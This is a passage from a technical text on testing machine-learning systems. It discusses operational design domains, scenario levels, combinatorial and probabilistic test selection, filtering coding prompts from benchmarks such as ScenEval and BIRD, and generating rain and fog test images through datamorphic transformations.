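$$W^s = \{w \in W : \alpha(w) \text{ satisfies the condition of } s\},$$

and the sensor function h turns them into the possible inputs, $h(W^s)$. One tuple stands for an enormous number of states and images. "Rain, night, motorway, sparse traffic" does not fix the colour of a single car.

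A separate range for each attribute is not always enough. The ISO draft describes a system that may drive at 70 km/h when it is dry but only at 40 km/h in rain. Listing "speed up to 70" and "rain or no rain" as independent entries would allow 70 km/h in rain. The ODD needs a statement that rules out driving faster than 40 km/h when it is raining, which Shakeri's grammar can express with "not" and "and". Time limits, such as the draft's example of two minutes of heavy rain, are harder to express because a tuple cannot show whether a car has reached the limit unless one of the attributes records how long the rain has lasted.

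### From a description to a test that can run

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer proposed in 2018 that engineers write driving scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "a car follows a lorry on a wet motorway, and the lorry brakes". A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and ranges, such as a lorry speed of 60 to 90 km/h, a gap of 20 to 80 metres between the vehicles, and rainfall of 0.5 to 2.5 millimetres an hour. A concrete scenario has one value for each parameter, such as 80 km/h, 35 metres and 2 millimetres an hour.

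The functional version suits early discussions of hazards, because people who cannot program can read it and object to it. Only the concrete version can run in a simulator or on a test track. The logical version is a set of concrete scenarios, and choosing which of them to run is a sampling problem, like choosing images of rain. Even a concrete scenario leaves some details unspecified, such as the colour of the lorry, so two simulators can produce different images from the same numbers. The ISO draft lists a fourth kind, the abstract scenario, between functional and logical.

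Database prompts can follow the same pattern. The functional version is "The user wants a report from a customer database." The logical version might allow two to six tables and one to three conditions on the rows. A concrete version is a complete prompt with named tables, which a tester can send to the model.

### Refining an ODD for the learned component

The machine-learning model in a vehicle or aircraft may be responsible for only a few of the conditions in which the whole system works. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, explain how engineers can derive the model's conditions from those of the whole product. They start with the operational domain, which they define as all foreseeable conditions in which the finished product must do its job. (Shakeri uses the term for every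 combination of attribute values, and ASAM for the real world as it is.) Engineers allocate part of this domain to a subsystem, then to the "machine-learning constituent" (the model together with the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs), and finally to the model itself, giving each layer its own ODD.

Kaakai and colleagues illustrate this with a notional flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and speed in which an aircraft may fly. They measure speed as a Mach number, the ratio of airspeed to the speed of sound. The constituent works during take-off, at Mach 0 to 0.4 and at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Some airports lie below sea level, but in the example there are too few recorded take-offs from them to train a model, so the engineers restrict the model to altitudes at or above sea level. The constituent must still handle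 the lower altitudes, for instance by detecting them and switching to a conventional program.

The same input can therefore be ordinary for one layer and out of bounds for another. A take-off at Mach 0.1 and sea level is on the edge of the model's ODD but well inside the constituent's. An aircraft at Mach 0.4 and 1,300 feet below sea level is outside the model's ODD but at a corner of the constituent's.

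Checking that each input is within its limits can miss two further problems. The first is a recording error. If someone mistakenly records an altitude of 20,000 feet as 2,000, the value falls inside the take-off range, and the model will return an answer suited to the wrong altitude. Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing the recorded value with an independent measurement. The second problem is a missing attribute. Their envelope leaves out air temperature, but sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number on a hot day. A model trained on data from cold airports can therefore misjudge a take-off even when altitude and Mach number are both within their limits, and no check on those two values can find the error.

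Real use can also show that the range was too small. For example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. Either the designers never meant to include these aircraft, or they left out a requirement and should have set the upper limit at Mach 0.5.

For the car in light rain, engineers might specify the camera's object detector only for rain below 1 millimetre an hour and rely more on radar between 1 and 2.5. The detector's ODD would then be narrower than the car's. Kaakai and colleagues also allow a model's ODD to extend beyond the system's to provide a safety margin.

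Sources disagree about what an operational design domain (ODD) should describe. J3016 attaches an ODD to a driving system or feature, and its examples describe the outside world. Kaakai and colleagues attach an ODD to the model as well and characterise it through data. Their possible parameters for an optical sensor include brightness, contrast and blur, which are properties of images. A limit could therefore be stated as "rain below 2.5 millimetres an hour" or as "contrast above a certain level".

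The ISO draft requires an operational design domain (ODD) that users can understand, which favours a limit on rainfall over a limit on image contrast. A driver can compare a rainfall limit with the weather forecast, and a regulator can enforce it, but nobody planning a journey can know what contrast the images will have.

But the detector receives only images. In the same rain, a camera can produce a clear image behind a clean windscreen and a useless one behind a smeared windscreen, and a limit on rainfall would accept or reject both. A tester can measure contrast in any image, even if nobody recorded the weather when it was taken. Such measurements don't identify what the image shows, so a sharp, bright photograph of the Chinese sign would satisfy every limit on contrast and blur, although the detector's designers never intended it to read that sign.

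Keeping both descriptions seems better than choosing one, provided that someone checks them against each other. The engineers can state a rainfall limit for the car and an image-quality limit for the detector, then drive in the permitted rain and count how many images fall below the quality limit. If many do, the car's ODD includes conditions that the detector can't handle reliably, and the engineers must either lower the rainfall limit or let another sensor take over.

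### Covering combinations of conditions

Even a short list of attributes produces many combinations. Suppose a tester uses four kinds of weather (dry, rain, fog and snow), three kinds of light (day, dusk and night), three kinds of road (motorway, city and country) and three levels of traffic (sparse, moderate and dense). These give 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations. Ten attributes with three values each would give 59,049.

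Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests needed. Its most common form, pairwise coverage, requires every pair of values from different attributes to appear together in at least one test. If weather has four values and light, road and traffic have three each, weather forms 12 pairs with each of the other three attributes, for 36 pairs. Light with road, light with traffic, and road with traffic form 9 pairs each, which brings the total to 63 pairs.

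One test contains six pairs, because four attributes can be paired in six ways. No set of fewer than 12 tests can cover everything, since weather and light alone form 12 pairs and each test includes only one of them. Twelve are also enough. Each cell below is one test, with the weather and light given by its row and column:

| Weather | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | motorway, sparse | city, moderate | country, dense |
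| Rain | city, dense | country, sparse | motorway, moderate |
| Fog | country, moderate | motorway, dense | city, sparse |
| Snow | motorway, moderate | city, dense | country, sparse |

Dense traffic, for example, appears in every row, in every column and on all three kinds of road.

Pairwise coverage can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. Suppose the detector fails on rainy nights in the city, where wet streets reflect shop signs and street lamps. The table includes a rainy night on a motorway, a rainy day in the city and a foggy night in the city, but no rainy night in the city. The detector could therefore pass all 12 tests and still fail on every rainy night in a city. The four attributes produce 135 combinations of three values, of which these 12 tests cover only 48. Covering all 135 would take at least 36 tests.

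A second limitation is that the table lists which combinations to test but not how many images each one needs. This matters more for learned models than for ordinary software. If a conventional program crashes whenever two settings occur together, one test with those settings will reveal it, but a detector usually fails on only some of the images. Detector B is right on 58% of rainy images, so with one image per cell and independent errors, it gets all three rainy tests right about 20% of the time. Each combination therefore needs enough images to estimate how often the detector fails.

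A tester can estimate a system's score on an untested combination of conditions from its scores on tested ones, but only by assuming how the conditions interact. Suppose a detector scores 98% on dry days, 88% on rainy days and 93% on dry nights. Rain lowers the score by ten points and darkness by five, so adding the losses predicts 83% on rainy nights. This assumes that rain lowers the score as much at night as by day. If headlight reflections become a problem only when the road is both wet and dark, the true figure could be 60%. A modest number of images from rainy nights would show whether the prediction can be trusted.

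Some combinations cannot occur, and a tester has to remove them without losing others. Suppose the authorities close all country roads in the test region when it snows. This eliminates 9 of the 108 combinations and one of the 63 pairs. The last cell of the table, a snowy night on a country road, is now impossible. The tester can change "country" to "city" in that cell, and the 12 tests then cover all 62 remaining pairs. Deleting the cell instead would remove the only test of snow at night and the only test of snow with sparse traffic.

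An aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet is an impossible combination of this kind. It satisfies both the speed and altitude limits of the flight envelope, but Kaakai and colleagues exclude it because no runway is that high. Testers should be more careful about excluding combinations that are merely forbidden. Pedestrians may not walk on motorways, but some do, and a tester who excluded that combination as impossible would leave a very dangerous situation untested.

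### Giving each combination a probability

A quarter of the 12 tests are in snow, whether the car is for sale in Norway or in Singapore. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a technical report from September 2026, objects to combinatorial testing because the resulting score is not tied to any particular place of use. It proposes instead to give every combination a probability and draw test cases at random according to those probabilities. The report develops this method for automatic trains that have to detect obstacles on the track.

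The modeller first lists the objects and attributes that matter and divides each attribute into classes that do not overlap. The classes should be fine enough that the failure rate is about the same throughout each combination of classes. For example, Detector B is right on 90% of drizzle images and 50% of images of heavier rain, so the modeller should split the class "rain". According to the report, nobody can refine the classes fully in practice, so the modeller should make the model as fine as resources allow.

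Assigning probabilities directly to the 108 combinations of weather, light, road and traffic would take 107 separate numbers, and adding one more kind of weather would mean revising them. In the report's method, the modeller instead provides the overall frequency of each value, which takes only nine numbers here and is often available from public records. The modeller then describes how the attributes depend on one another, and an algorithm calculates the probabilities of the combinations.

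Snow and temperature make a simple case. Suppose that 40% of operating time is cold and 60% warm, and that it snows 10% of the time, rains 30% and is dry for the other 60%. If temperature and weather were independent, the model would produce warm snow 6% of the time. The modeller adds a rule that gives warm snow a probability of zero. Merely discarding those cases would distort the rest, because snow would then make up only 4 of the remaining 94 percentage points, or about 4.3%, instead of the 10% in the weather records. The algorithm has to find probabilities that obey the rule and still add up to the right totals:

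| | Snow | Rain | Dry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 10% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Warm | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Total | 10% | 30% | 60% | 100% |

All of the snow now falls in cold weather, and rain and dry weather keep their proportion of one to two at both temperatures.

Most dependencies are looser than this. Afternoons are usually warmer than nights, but not always. The modeller can draw a curve F(t) for the typical temperature at time t. Among all joint distributions $\pi$ with the correct overall frequencies of times and temperatures, the algorithm looks for the one that stays closest to the curve:

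$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{t,T} \pi(t,T)\,\lvert T - F(t)\rvert .$$

This is a transport problem, like finding the cheapest way to move goods from warehouses to shops, but with probability in place of goods and distance from the curve in place of shipping cost. The closest fit usually has too little variation, since real afternoons are sometimes cold, so the modeller can add noise. A single parameter controls how much probability spreads to neighbouring classes, and the algorithm then adjusts the result until the overall frequencies are right again.

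A tester can restrict the model to one scenario, such as rain, by keeping only the combinations with rain and rescaling their probabilities to add up to one. The result approximates $P_s$, the distribution needed to compute a score for rain. The report uses the same step to set requirements for groups of people. In its example, a train's detector may miss at most one person in 100 million. A detector that misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and two dark-skinned people in 100 million meets this requirement on average, to within rounding, if the groups are equally large. The report argues that the limit should apply to each group separately, in which case this detector would fail.

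The report also derives how many test cases are enough. Let $p_0$ be the highest acceptable failure rate and p the rate that the developers expect, which the report takes to be half of $p_0$. Let $\alpha$ be the permitted risk of rejecting a system that really is that good, and $\beta$ the permitted risk of accepting one that only reaches $p_0$. The number of randomly drawn cases must be at least

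$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\,\sigma + z_\beta\,\sigma_0}{p_0 - p}\right)^2 .$$

Here $\sigma^2 = p(1-p)$ and $\sigma_0^2 = p_0(1-p_0)$ are the variances of a single pass-or-fail result at the two failure rates. The values $z_\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ come from the normal distribution and equal about 1.645 for a risk of 5%. With both risks at 5%, the formula gives 764 cases for a limit of 4% failures and about 315,000 for a limit of one failure in 10,000. Labelling that many real images is expensive, so the report recommends combining the method with simulation.

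The report says that in earlier experiments even rough statistical models did significantly better than combinatorial selection. Those experiments came from the same group, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. The result is plausible if the aim is to predict accuracy in use, since a test set that resembles real use should predict it better. But pairwise coverage aims to test every pair, which random sampling does not guarantee. If snow at dusk makes up 0.1% of driving, a random sample of 764 cases has about a 47% chance of containing none. A tester who wants both can draw the random sample to estimate accuracy, then add cases for the pairs it missed and report their results separately.

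## Selecting existing inputs: the case of coding prompts

After choosing which conditions to cover, a tester needs a set of test inputs for each one. If a large collection of inputs already exists, the tester can select those that meet the condition. This works well for coding prompts, because textbooks, forums and the logs of coding assistants contain many of them. It works less well for rare or dangerous conditions because, as Paul and colleagues point out, data for these are hard to collect.

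Some collections are already divided. APPS, a set of 10,000 Python problems from coding challenges, has three levels of difficulty. CoderEval has six levels, based on how much surrounding code a function depends on. But a difficulty level doesn't help a tester find tasks about dates. Testers can divide one collection in many ways if it includes metadata, which are facts recorded about each input.

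### ScenEval's fields and filters

ScenEval, which Paul and colleagues built in 2024, is a benchmark of 12,864 Java programming tasks. Of these, 10,500 come from the programming forum Stack Overflow, 1,306 from four textbooks and 1,058 from the tutorial site W3Resource. The researchers entered the textbook tasks and their metadata by hand and used scripts for the online ones. They then removed forum questions that did not ask for code and left the wording of the rest unchanged.

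The record for each task has an identifier, a title, a version number, the programming language, a description, and lists of sources, topics and reference solutions. A reference solution is a program that counts as a correct answer in the benchmark. Each has its own source and three measures of complexity: number of lines, cyclomatic complexity and cognitive complexity. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a program. It is 1 for a program with no branches and goes up by one with each simple decision. Cognitive complexity is meant to reflect how hard the code is to read, so decisions nested inside other decisions count for more.

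One textbook task is to write a class called ComparableCircle that can compare circles by area. The task's topics are "abstract classes" and "interfaces", so it belongs to both topic subsets.

Four filters select tasks by source, topic, range of complexity and range of years. Applying one filter to the output of another gives the intersection of two subsets. In an example from Paul and colleagues, the tester selects tasks about threads, keeps those from the forum, and then keeps those from after 2010. The order makes no difference, because whether a task passes one filter does not depend on the others. Testers can also save subsets and merge them.

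Combining filters quickly leaves few tasks. *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2025) used a random sample of 1,000 ScenEval tasks, half of them from the forum. The forum half covered 18 topics, with an average of 28 tasks per topic and only five in the smallest. If a model solves 67% of 28 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points. Dividing those 28 tasks into four levels of complexity would leave about seven per level.

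### What the filters showed about ChatGPT

Paul and colleagues mark answers using software that generates tests automatically from a program. Tests generated from the reference solution can catch omission errors, where the model's program fails to do something it should, but not commission errors, where it does something extra, such as running malicious code. The researchers therefore generate tests from the model's program too, and count an answer as correct only if both programs pass all the tests.

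ChatGPT's first answer was correct on 75.64% of the tasks from textbooks and the tutorial site, but on only 67.07% of those from the forum. Since forum questions make up 82% of ScenEval, a single score for the whole collection would be about 69%, close to the forum figure.

ChatGPT did worst on streams, lambda expressions, multithreading and data structures. The paper's abstract also lists recursive methods. Streams and lambda expressions are compact ways of processing data in Java, and a multithreaded program does several things at once. ChatGPT also did worse as the cyclomatic complexity of the reference solution rose. Both findings could have had the same cause if the weak topics contained the most complex tasks, so the researchers divided each weak topic by complexity. Within every one, performance declined as complexity rose. It remains unclear whether multithreading is harder for the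 model than, say, string handling at the same level of complexity.

The 2025 study tested four models released between 2021 and 2023. Gemini Pro 1.0 solved 74.3% of the 1,000 tasks, Codex and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) each solved about 68%, and Falcon-7B solved 47%. Paul and colleagues also counted code smells, which are signs that a program will be hard to maintain, such as missing comments or unexplained numbers. Compared with the human reference solutions, ChatGPT's programs had 165% more smells on encapsulation (keeping one part's internal data separate from the rest of the program) and 146% more on arrays, but 24% fewer on regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. These topic figures are better for comparing topics than as absolute counts. ChatGPT's are all below 10 smells per program, but its average over the whole sample is 31.8, so the two sets of figures almost certainly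 measure different things.

All of these results are now out of date. A model from 2026 may be weak on quite different topics, and only testing it on the same subsets would show which ones.

### Building the database scenario

The 25 topics in the 2025 sample include strings, arrays and inheritance, but not databases, so a tester who wants database prompts has to create that label. Suppose the tester has 20,000 prompts from a coding assistant's logs (all numbers in this example are invented).

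The tester first writes down the condition, for instance "a correct answer contains at least one SQL statement", and then decides the border cases. This condition includes a request to speed up a slow query, as well as the request for a club's booking website, which needs a database even though the prompt doesn't mention one. It excludes a request for code that leaves the SQL to a library. It is best to decide these cases before seeing any scores, because afterwards it is tempting to exclude the prompts that the model got wrong.

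The tester then needs a way to apply the condition to 20,000 prompts. A simple filter keeps every prompt that contains "SQL", "database", "query" or "table". It will wrongly keep a request to centre a table on a web page and miss the request for the booking website. Another shortcut is to keep the prompts whose logged answer contains SQL. But if the model under test wrote those answers, this removes the prompts where it should have used a database but didn't, and the test should find those failures.

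Suppose the keyword filter keeps 2,000 prompts and rejects 18,000. The tester reads a random 200 of the kept prompts and finds that 160 belong to the scenario. The tester also reads a random 600 of the rejected prompts and finds that 20 belong. Scaled up to the whole collection, the estimates are:

| | Belong | Do not belong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Rejected | 600 | 17,400 | 18,000 |
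| Total | 2,200 | 17,800 | 20,000 |

Precision is the share of kept prompts that belong to the scenario. Recall is the share of the scenario's prompts that the filter kept. If C is the collection, F the set of kept prompts and $D^s$ the scenario sub-domain, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|F \cap D^s|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|F \cap D^s|}{|C \cap D^s|}.$$

The precision here is 1,600 out of 2,000, or 80%, and the recall is 1,600 out of 2,200, or about 73%. A precision of 100% would make the test set valid. The recall is less certain because it depends on the 20 coding prompts found in a sample of 600 rejected ones. Given sampling error alone, the filter could have missed between about 390 and 920 coding prompts, which puts the recall between 64% and 80%. A tester cannot estimate recall without reading some of the rejected prompts.

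Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, measured both the precision and the recall of an automated reviewer. They built it to find faulty examples in benchmarks for text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question in ordinary language into an SQL query. Two of the researchers independently checked each example that the reviewer flagged, and the whole team discussed any disagreements. On a benchmark called BIRD Mini-Dev, they confirmed 83% of the flagged examples, which is the reviewer's precision. To measure recall, they used a list of 161 faulty examples from an earlier audit by SQL experts, and found that the reviewer had caught 85.7% of them. This figure covers only faults that the audit had already found, and the list was far from complete, since Jin and Zhu ended up with about 263 faulty examples.

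In the invented example, the effect of the filter's mistakes depends on how hard the misplaced prompts are. Suppose the model solves these shares of each group:

| Group | Prompts | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, and belong | 1,600 | 70% |
| Kept, but do not belong | 400 | 90% |
| Belong, but rejected | 600 | 45% |

The model's accuracy is 74% on the 2,000 prompts the filter kept, and 70% once the 400 that do not belong to the scenario are removed. Its accuracy on all 2,200 prompts in the scenario is (1,120 + 270) / 2,200, or about 63%. Testing on the filtered prompts therefore overstates accuracy by about 11 points, mostly because the filter left out prompts that belong to the scenario.

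The rejected prompts might well be harder, because the model has to infer that the user needs a database. If they were no harder than the rest, the model would solve 70% of them too, and the low recall would not bias the score. The tester can remove the wrongly kept prompts by reading everything the filter kept, but this will not recover the missing ones.

Testers can therefore benefit from starting with a broad filter and checking the results afterwards. Adding words such as "save", "records" and "log in" to the filter might produce 6,000 prompts, of which 2,100 belong to the scenario. Recall would rise to 95% and precision would fall to 35%. Checking a random 1,000 of the 6,000 would yield about 350 prompts that belong, enough for a useful test set.

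### How well existing collections represent database work

Most testers don't have access to 20,000 logged prompts, but they can use public collections. The question is how closely these resemble the requests developers send an assistant when building a database component.

Textbook exercises have clear wording and known solutions, but they are written to teach one topic at a time. A student starts with an empty file, whereas a developer often needs to change a database that already holds years of data. Forum questions come from people with real problems, but people usually post only after failing to find the answer elsewhere, so easy requests are probably under-represented. People posting on a forum also have to explain their situation to strangers, while a coding assistant may already have access to the project's files. ChatGPT's results on ScenEval differed by more than eight points between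 the two kinds of source, so the choice of source can affect the score.

Text-to-SQL benchmarks are much closer to the subject. Each example has a question, a database and a reference query. BIRD covers 37 subject areas, and its public ranking has results for 100 methods. All its prompts ask for SQL, so precision is not a problem. But BIRD Mini-Dev is a selection of 500 examples, and the version that Jin and Zhu checked contains only SELECT statements, which read data. The developer of a database component also has to create tables and to add, change and delete records. The set therefore represents "asking questions of an existing database" much better than "building a database".

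Spider 2.0-Snow, a variant of the Spider 2.0 benchmark, has harder queries and larger databases, which average 812 columns. A score on it may be a better guide to how a model performs on a large company's data, but a poor guide to how it performs on a club's bookings.

A well-chosen prompt can still lead to a wrong score if its reference answer is wrong. Jin and Zhu found errors in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public reference queries. They used the August 2025 version of Spider 2.0-Snow, and its maintainers updated those queries in October. One BIRD question asks which state special school has the most pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query uses a column that also counts kindergarten. The prompt belongs to the database scenario, but a model that correctly leaves out kindergarten could be marked wrong.

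To measure the effect, Jin and Zhu drew 100 random examples from the 1,534 in BIRD's development set, corrected the errors, and reran 16 open-source systems. The systems' scores changed by between −7% and +31% relative to their original scores, and some systems moved nine places in the ranking. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. The rankings before and after the corrections had a correlation of only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order. The small sample is unlikely to be the main reason for this low correlation, because the ranking on the same 100 examples before correction had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set.

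Jin and Zhu also count ambiguous questions as errors. This is reasonable for a test with only one accepted answer, but real users often ask ambiguous questions. Rewriting them makes the marking fairer but the prompts less realistic. A tester who wants to represent real use could keep the original wording and accept either a request for clarification or any answer that fits a sensible reading.

### Classifying what people ask for

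Logs of coding assistants are the most direct evidence of what people ask for, and several studies from 2026 classify such logs. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) uses the language model Gemma 4-31B to give each user message one of 16 labels, taken from a scheme that the software company JetBrains used to analyse its own assistant. The study applies the same labels and instructions to real sessions, three public collections of conversations, and benchmark prompts. Different definitions therefore cannot explain differences between these sources, although the classifier could make more mistakes on one source than on another.

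Each message gets only one label, for its main request, so the classifier can miss a scenario that often appears as part of a larger job. If a developer writes "fix the failing login test and add a phone column to the customer table", the classifier might label the message as a bug fix and leave out the database task. ScenEval avoids this problem because its tasks can have more than one topic.

The study also classifies each message independently. By contrast, *Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of 11,579 sessions in programming editors, gives its classifier the preceding conversation, which it needs to classify messages such as "continue". Only 1.62% of the messages ended up solely in the category "Others". This suggests that the categories cover most of what people write, but checking whether the labels are correct requires a hand-labelled sample.

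These labels mostly describe the kind of work, while "database" describes its subject. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, has categories such as debugging, documentation and data analysis. Debugging can involve a slow SQL query or a broken web page, so a tester would need a second label to separate them. The study reports both the number of messages in a category and how many users make at least one such request. Both figures are useful for database work, which could be a small share of all messages even if most developers need it occasionally.

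Public code offers weaker evidence. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) sorts 500 code comments that mention AI tools into six kinds of activity, such as writing code and fixing bugs. *Developers and Generative AI* (2026) groups the tasks for which open-source developers say they used ChatGPT into seven categories. One of these is generating or manipulating data, which could cover both an SQL query and a file of made-up customer names. Both studies miss any use that developers did not mention. And when a developer comments that Copilot wrote the tests in a file, the comment does not include the prompt, so a tester cannot try that prompt on another model.

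According to Paul and colleagues, no code-generation benchmark is presented as representing the real distribution of coding problems, and it may be impossible to build one that represents it for all developers, because their work varies so much. A more realistic aim is to represent one group of users. A company that wants to test its own assistant could draw a few hundred database prompts from its logs and write tests for them. It could also use BIRD to test queries that read data, and report that score separately.

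### Complexity describes the answer

ScenEval's complexity filter measures a task's reference solution, so a tester cannot apply it to logged prompts, which do not come with one. A developer typing a new prompt cannot check whether the task is below "cyclomatic complexity 5" either, because the program has not been written yet.

The measure also depends on who wrote the solution. In Paul and colleagues' record for the ComparableCircle task, the textbook's solution has a cyclomatic complexity of 4, and a solution from a website has 3. A filter for tasks with a complexity of at least 4 would include or exclude the task depending on which solution it used.

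ChatGPT's code had the same cyclomatic complexity as the reference solution on only 18.56% of tasks. Some of the mismatch comes from wrong answers, which were simpler than the reference more often than they were more complex. But correct answers matched the reference even less often, at 13.11%. Their average difference from it was 1.92, which is large given that the reference solutions averaged only 5.25. Two correct programs for the same prompt can therefore easily fall into different complexity groups.

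Reference complexity is still useful for analysing test results. If a model fails mostly on tasks with complex reference solutions, its developers learn where it may need improvement. But whether a task is "complex" in this sense depends on a particular answer as well as the prompt, and the prompt alone may not determine it. Estimating how often real users ask for such tasks would also require writing reference solutions for a sample of logged prompts.

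To define a condition that can be checked before the model answers, a tester needs features of the prompt and its context. For database work, these could include the number of tables in the existing database, the number of conditions the user states, and whether the request changes stored data. The wording alone may provide little information, because the descriptions in the 1,000-task sample average about 20 words. Experienced developers could also rate the difficulty of each prompt without seeing a solution. The tester can then compare the model's accuracy on prompts rated easy with its accuracy on prompts rated hard, using new prompts that were not used to choose the features or set the ratings.

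## Making new inputs: the case of rain and fog

A tester can only select inputs that somebody has already collected. Collections contain many database prompts but very few images of pedestrians in dense fog. Suppose that 0.2% of a car company's images show dense fog, and that a tenth of those include a pedestrian. The tester would need about two million images to get 400 suitable ones, and most of the 400 might come from the same few mornings.

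Finding images with dense fog would also be hard. A million images would include 2,000 of them. A fog classifier that catches all 2,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag another 9,980, so about five out of six flagged images would not show dense fog.

Some conditions are too dangerous to stage, such as a child running in front of a car in fog. Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) write in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* that developers of safety-critical systems often have to test before useful data from real operation exist. Testers can then photograph bad weather, add it to clear images, or render scenes in a simulator.

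### Photographing real bad weather

ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, contains real driving images taken in fog, in rain, in snow and at night. The "correspondences" are clear-weather images of the same places. Ruck and colleagues use 3,566 ACDC images as their reference for what real bad conditions look like.

Real images taken in rain also show other things that change when it rains. People carry umbrellas, drivers switch on their headlights, and there are fewer cyclists. These changes belong in a test of the rain scenario, because the detector has to find people under umbrellas. But they make a low score harder to explain, since the umbrellas rather than the rain may be causing the detector's errors.

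The tester also can't choose how hard it rains. If a car's operational design domain ends at 2.5 millimetres an hour, the most useful images are taken just below that limit, and there may be hardly any. Annotators then have to mark objects they can barely see. Lukić, Sprockhoff and colleagues (2023), at the German Aerospace Center, note that tests with real systems are closer to actual use than simulations but cost more and take longer to set up.

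### Adding weather to clear images

Let T be an existing test set, usually from normal conditions, and let f be a program that adds rain or fog to an image. The new test set is

$$T' = \{f(x) \mid x \in T\}.$$

Each original image x is called a seed, and the altered image f(x) is its mutant. A thousand labelled clear images yield a thousand foggy ones, and the tester can reuse the labels if they are still correct. Because each mutant shows the same street as its seed, a drop in the score cannot come from a difference in traffic. The method also works for text. Paul and colleagues cite a study of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot that paraphrased coding tasks by translating them into French and back.

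T' can be valid for fog but unrepresentative, because its contents come from T. Likewise, adding rain to images from a sunny afternoon produces images of people in T-shirts sitting outside cafés in a downpour.

Real rain changes the world before the camera records it. If w is the dry state of a street, r(w) the same street in rain and h the sensor function, a perfect transformation would satisfy

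$$f(h(w)) = h(r(w)).$$

No program can achieve this for every street. Two streets might look identical when dry, although one drains well and the other floods. Since their clear images are the same, f gives both the same rainy image, which must be wrong for at least one of them. At best, f produces an image that rain could plausibly have caused.

Fog shows what information a program needs. A standard physical model calculates the new brightness of each pixel p as

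$$f(x)_p = x_p\, e^{-\beta d_p} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d_p}),$$

where $x_p$ is the original brightness, $d_p$ the distance to the object in that pixel, A the brightness of the fog, and β its density. The object's contrast with the fog shrinks by the factor $e^{-\beta d_p}$. If visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, then β is about 3 divided by the visibility. In fog with a visibility of 150 metres, a pedestrian 30 metres away keeps about 55% of the original contrast, and one 90 metres away keeps about 17%.

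An ordinary photograph doesn't record distances, so the program has to estimate them, and errors in the estimates can leave visible flaws. Simpler filters fade the whole image by the same amount, which leaves the far pedestrian too clear or the near one too faint. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) notes that common test filters define the severity of fog by software settings, whereas physical models define it by quantities such as visibility. A tester can compare a visibility of 150 metres, but not a "severity 3", with the limit in an operational design domain.

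A third way is to give an image-editing model a clear-weather image and ask for heavy rain and a wet road. The model can add reflections, which a simple filter can't, but it can also redraw parts of the scene that the tester wanted to keep.

### Early experiments with seeds and mutants

In *Datamorphic Testing*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2018) turned the idea into a general method. A datamorphism transforms one or more existing inputs into a new one, using parameters such as intensity. Each datamorphism has a condition for when it applies. For example, adding glasses to a face makes sense when testing a photo-tagging program, but not when testing a passport gate where travellers must take their glasses off.

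The tester first divides the operating conditions into normal and abnormal ones. Inputs from the normal conditions serve as seeds. For each abnormal condition, the tester looks for a datamorphism that turns inputs from the seed scenario, such as clear weather, into inputs for the mutant scenario, such as rain. If nobody can implement one, the tester has to collect real inputs for that condition.

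Datamorphisms can also be applied one after another. Zhu and colleagues remark that the order often makes no difference when editing faces. The order can matter for weather, however. Adding rain and then darkening the image produces faint streaks, while darkening the image before adding rain may leave bright streaks against a black sky.

A rule called a metamorphism states how the output should respond to the change. For a face recogniser, the rule for glasses is

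$$\text{FaceOf}(\text{AddGlasses}(x)) = \text{FaceOf}(x).$$

This rule can serve as a test oracle even if the tester doesn't know who is in the photograph. However, a recogniser that gives the same wrong name both times will pass.

Zhu and colleagues made 2,600 mutants by applying 13 transformations to photographs of 200 people, such as adding glasses, changing the hair colour or making the person look younger. Four commercial or open-source face recognisers scored each mutant's similarity to the original photograph from 0 to 100. The rule required a score of at least 80. The average scores were 99.7 for Tencent, 94.8 for Baidu, 93.1 for Face++ and about 80.3 for SeetaFace.

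The researchers then tested the same recognisers on 2,600 real photographs from another collection. The average scores on mutants and on real photographs had a correlation of 0.99, but this comes from only four pairs of averages, one for each recogniser. The real photographs also showed different people, and the researchers did not match them to the 13 transformations. The result suggests that mutants can rank recognisers much as real photographs do, but it can't show whether artificial glasses cause the same errors as real ones.

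Zhu and colleagues also treat the high similarity scores as evidence that the mutants are valid. This is circular, because the scores come from the systems under test. A low score could mean that the recogniser failed or that the edit turned the face into someone else's. One of the 13 transformations changes a woman's face into a man's, and it is doubtful whether a good recogniser should still report the same person.

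Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) applied transformations to driving with a tool called DeepTest. They tested three neural networks that calculate a steering angle from camera images and had placed second, third and sixth in a contest run by the online school Udacity. They made rain and fog with filters from Adobe Photoshop, and assumed that the correct steering angle stays the same. DeepTest accepts a network's answer if

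$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{t,i})^2 \le \lambda\, \text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}.$$

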